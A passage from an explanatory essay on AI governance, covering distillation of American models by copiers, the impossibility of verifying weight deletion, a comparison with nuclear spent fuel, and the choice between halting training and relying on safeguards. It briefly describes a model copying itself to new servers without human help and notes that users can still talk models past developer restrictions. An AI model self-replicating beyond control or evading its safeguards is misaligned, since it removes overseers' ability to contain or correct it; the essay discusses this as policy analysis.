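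The cap counts the compute that went into the copy but not the original. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the American agencies make a similar complaint about money, that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained this way.

Providers can look for accounts that run day and night, or for groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies also suggest that providers give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or quietly switch them to a weaker model, which would also penalise any honest customers they wrongly suspect. These defences don't work against people who buy logs of legitimate users' conversations, a practice that Tom's Hardware describes as hard to stop. If a few thousand answers are sometimes enough to teach a model a skill, as in the experiments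 with small models, a careful copier might look like an ordinary heavy user.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

If a finished model turned out to be dangerous, its owner might offer to delete it. To reassure a rival, the owner would have to prove that no copy existed anywhere.

Ordinary training makes it very hard to account for every copy of a model. Barnett explains that developers run many copies of the weights on different chips during training and save numerous checkpoints. Surveillance that begins only when the model is finished may therefore miss some copies. Inspectors could demand tamper-proof logs of every copy, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring the physical behaviour of the hardware. This would be easier for the developer than for any outside thief, and a government that has just promised to give up a powerful model has a strong motive to keep one copy.

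An owner could delete a model and have no way to prove it. The other side would then have to decide whether to keep its own copy in case the owner had kept one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and thinks governments would have to keep monitoring the developer's inference even after a deletion.

### Spent fuel and model weights

Spent fuel poses a similar problem, because shutting a reactor down doesn't remove the plutonium already in the fuel. The JCPOA called for Arak's spent fuel to be counted and shipped abroad. That would have worked because each fuel assembly is a physical object in one place, so Iran would no longer have had the plutonium it shipped out. But a developer that sends its model weights abroad can keep an identical copy.

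Iran would also have had to reprocess spent fuel before using it in a weapon, whereas a trained model's weights need no further processing, only chips to run on. A limit on chips partly serves the same purpose as the reprocessing ban, but a cluster large enough to run one copy of a model is ordinary business equipment.

Containment is the part of the nuclear solution that applies best to existing models. Governments could require developers to keep powerful models on monitored hardware from the first day of training, much as inspectors kept spent fuel under seal and camera. But gaps in the monitoring record do much more harm with weights than with fuel. When the IAEA's inspectors returned to Bushehr in June 2026 after about nine months away, they could in principle count the assemblies and see whether any were missing. If inspectors lost access to a data centre for one afternoon and then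 found the weights still in place, they would not know whether somebody had copied them.

### Stopping beforehand or relying on safeguards

Barnett concludes that governments have to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling its use afterwards would be much harder. Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Barnett worries most about a model that could copy itself to new servers without human help. He cites a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet as ways to stop such a model, but he doubts that even these would be enough.

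The alternative is to let developers train powerful models, keep the weights secure, and supervise how people use them. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that an international agreement might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong security for weights. Supporters can point out that a company can withdraw or correct a model it hosts itself, that tests of a finished model reveal more than a guess based on its compute, and that society benefits in the meantime. Defenders could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

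Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may stay much easier to carry out than to defend against. Even where defences eventually catch up, the period before they do may be dangerous. They add that people can still talk leading models into giving answers the developers tried to prevent.

The choice depends heavily on how much harm a single copy could do. If the damage grows with the number of users, as with fraud, keeping most copies under supervision prevents most of it. But if one copy in the wrong hands is enough for a catastrophe, every copy has to stay secure indefinitely. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance a year of losing its weights, the chance that none of them does over five years is only 28 percent.

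It is too late to prevent models that are already public, so governments can only limit large modifications to them and strengthen defences. For future models, the case for preventing training is strong if one leak could be catastrophic, since nothing done afterwards reliably reverses a leak. But governments would have to give up a model before anyone could show what it would do. Relying on safeguards instead lets them wait for that evidence, provided that no copy escapes before the tests are finished.
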